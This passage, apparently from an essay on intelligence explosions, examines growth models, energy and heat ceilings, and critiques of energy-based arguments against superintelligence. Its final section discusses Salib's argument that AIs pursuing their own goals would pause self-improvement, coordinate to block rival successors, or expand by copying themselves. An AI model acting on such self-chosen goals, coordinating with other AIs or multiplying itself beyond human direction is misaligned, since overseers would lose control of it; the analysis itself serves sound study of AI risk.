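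The robots in the table follow the same mathematics. If their growth rate doubles every three doublings, *r* is 1⅓, and without a minimum doubling time their number would become infinite in a little over four years. With the six-week minimum, their growth instead becomes exponential, though still very fast.

Ord thinks a minimum generation time is likely. Some self-improvement loops, such as an AI rewriting the software that gives it tools and instructions, take seconds, but they probably run out of improvements quickly unless the model itself gets better. Designing a better training run takes months. Developing the next generation of chip-making machines can take decades. He sketches an explosion that begins with exponential growth at human speed, accelerates as AI takes over the research, settles into a faster exponential at machine speed, and then levels off.

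A physical ceiling enters such a model as a braking term that is tiny at first. For power use *P* with a ceiling *K*, the standard equation is

d*P*/d*t* = *gP* − *gP*²/*K*

where *g* is the growth rate without the ceiling. The next table starts from today's data centers, doubles once a year and sets the ceiling at 12,000 TW.

| Year | Power without a ceiling (TW) | Power with a ceiling (TW) |
|---|---|---|
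| 6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 12 | 205 | 201 |
| 15 | 1,640 | 1,440 |
| 18 | 13,100 | 6,260 |
| 21 | 105,000 | 10,800 |

After twelve years, the ceiling has reduced power use by less than 2 percent, although the system already uses ten times as much energy as all of humanity does now. Growth slows noticeably only in the last few doublings. A real system might instead grow at full speed and then stop abruptly, but in either case the ceiling hardly affects the earlier growth.

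### Whether energy rules out a superintelligence

Some skeptics think energy would stop a superintelligence from existing at all. The strongest version comes from Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*. They estimate its power use as

*E* = *E*(brain) × *f* × *G* × *s*

*E*(brain) is the 12 watts they assign to a human brain, and *f* is how much more energy computers need to do the same thinking. *G* is the number of people the machine must match, and *s* is how far it must surpass them. They set *s* at 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's.

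Stiefel and Coggan estimate *f* from the Blue Brain Project, a detailed simulation of a mouse's brain cells. Simulating 10 million neurons used 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours for each second of the neurons' activity. At the scale of a human brain, the simulation would use 2.7 gigawatts. After correcting for the slow speed, they put *f* at 2.7 × 10¹³.

A machine three times as capable as one person would then need 970 TW, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. A machine three times as capable as all 8 billion people would need 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts. If that machine were on Earth, the planet's surface would have to reach about 23,000 K to radiate that much heat.

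Both results are about four times too high because 2.7 gigawatts divided by 12 watts is 225 million, not the 900 million they use. This error matters little for an estimate that spans ten orders of magnitude. A more serious problem is that the Blue Brain Project reproduces the electrical and chemical details of neurons to study them, and an AI may not need most of those details to solve problems.

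Stiefel and Coggan anticipate this objection. They reply that a machine as intelligent as a person must carry out computations as complex as a brain's, and that leaving out the biological detail might reduce the power needed by a factor of 1,000 at most. But that would reduce the 970 TW to 0.97 TW, which is less than the generating capacity of the United States. With the arithmetic corrected, the figure is 0.24 TW, about five times what data centers use today. Their argument then rules out only a machine that must match all of humanity using the same power per brain, and a system could far exceed the best human minds without doing that.

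Stiefel and Coggan softened their main claim slightly before publication. In their preprint, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, they wrote that energy use "will prevent" a superintelligence on present hardware, while in the published version they called present hardware "a significant if not insurmountable barrier". In both versions, they call a superintelligence highly unlikely in the foreseeable future and suggest that imitating biology might solve the energy problem.

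Jacob Cannell makes a more careful argument about efficiency. He disputes Yudkowsky's claim that the brain uses about a million times more energy than physics requires, which would leave an AI enormous room for improvement. Cannell argues that a synapse, the connection between two neurons, needs more energy than a simple on-off switch because it does more, and that sending signals between neurons also unavoidably takes a lot of energy. He thinks the brain is close to the efficiency limit for conventional, irreversible computing. If he is right, no AI could quickly redesign its hardware to become a million times more efficient than a brain.

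A calculation in the discussion of Cannell's essay starts from the assumption that it takes ten graphics chips and 10 kilowatts to match one person. A superintelligence equal to 10 billion people would then need 100 billion chips and 100 terawatts, five times the world's current energy use. A millionfold gain in efficiency would reduce this to 100,000 chips and 100 megawatts, which a single data center could handle.

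Several participants replied that a superintelligence could simply be bigger. A brain runs on about 20 watts because it has to fit inside a skull and live on food, but a computer can be the size of a factory. Another pointed out that people with brains of about the same size differ greatly in ability, so better software might achieve a lot on the same hardware. Cannell accepts that machines can surpass people, but he expects this to happen gradually because buying or building ten times as many chips takes a long time.

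This is a reasonable case against a sudden explosion but a weak one against a superintelligence. The Earth could hold 1.2 trillion human equivalents at 10 kilowatts each, or about 150 for every living person, before a runaway might begin. Heat would matter sooner if Cannell is right, because the system would have to grow by adding hardware. But if Yudkowsky is right about efficiency, an AI could become enormously capable while producing very little heat.

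### What limits AI today

In 2025, AI used about a quarter of data centers' electricity, or roughly 12 gigawatts. That would have to double about 20 times to start a runaway, and AI would reach many other limits first.

The supply of chips is one. Making more of them requires new factories, which take years to build, and making much better ones may require new kinds of machinery. Developing that machinery is the slowest part of the process, by the timescales in Ord's August 2026 paper.

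Electricity is another limit, though the shortage is local. The world generates far more power than AI uses, but a large data center needs a lot of it in one place, and new power plants and transmission lines usually take years to build. In the 2023 discussion of Cannell's essay, one participant argued that AI was short of chips and better algorithms, not energy. Another replied that the power use of graphics chips was roughly doubling with each generation, so electricity could soon become the main running cost. Both can be right, because a company with plenty of chips still needs enough power on site to run them.

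Heat already limits AI at the scale of chips and data centers. Thorstad notes that a circuit overheats if too much energy passes through it, which is one reason engineers can't keep packing transistors more tightly. A data center must also get rid of its heat, and a 1-gigawatt site that did this entirely by evaporating water would need about 35,000 tonnes a day. Engineers can solve these problems with better cooling or a different site, but solving them allows further growth, which brings the planetary limit closer.

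If an AI grew slowly today, that would not be evidence that it was restraining itself to limit heat, because a shortage of chips or power would explain the slow growth much better.

### An AI that fears its successor

A superintelligence might also limit its own growth for a reason unrelated to heat. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI able to build a more capable successor would face the same danger people face in building AI. The successor might have different goals and be powerful enough to pursue them in ways that harm its maker.

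Giving the successor a copy of the AI's goal might not help. Salib imagines an AI that gets credit only for the paperclips it makes itself. If it builds a better paperclip maker with the same rule, the new machine gets credit only for its own paperclips, so it has reason to take the original AI's resources. An AI could try changing itself in small steps and undoing them if its goals began to shift, but Salib replies that once its goals had changed, it would want to keep the new ones.

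He therefore expects AIs to stop improving themselves for a while at around human level, if they have the choice. A mind at that level can understand the danger, but humans haven't yet worked out how to give a more capable AI the goals they want. The pause would end once the AIs solved this problem, or if people improved the AIs instead.

One objection is that even if 99 of 100 AIs refuse to build a successor, the one that doesn't care whether its goals survive may build it anyway. Salib replies that AIs may be better than people at cooperating to prevent this. His argument then depends on the same ability to make and enforce agreements that rivals would need to limit heat.

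The two kinds of restraint would slow different parts of an intelligence explosion. Fear of a successor would slow the software loop, which produces almost no extra heat, and could begin when AI reaches roughly human level. Concern about heat would slow the industrial loop, probably many doublings later, and could end once the machines moved into space. Neither would necessarily lead to the other. For example, a system that had solved the problem of its successor's goals could keep improving its software while holding its power use steady.

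A system that distrusted new designs might instead expand by running more copies of itself. The copies would have to share its goals closely enough not to become rivals, but it wouldn't have to trust a mind more capable than its own. Doubling its capacity would then take twice as many chips and twice as much power, so it would reach the heat limit after much smaller gains in ability than a system that also improved its software.
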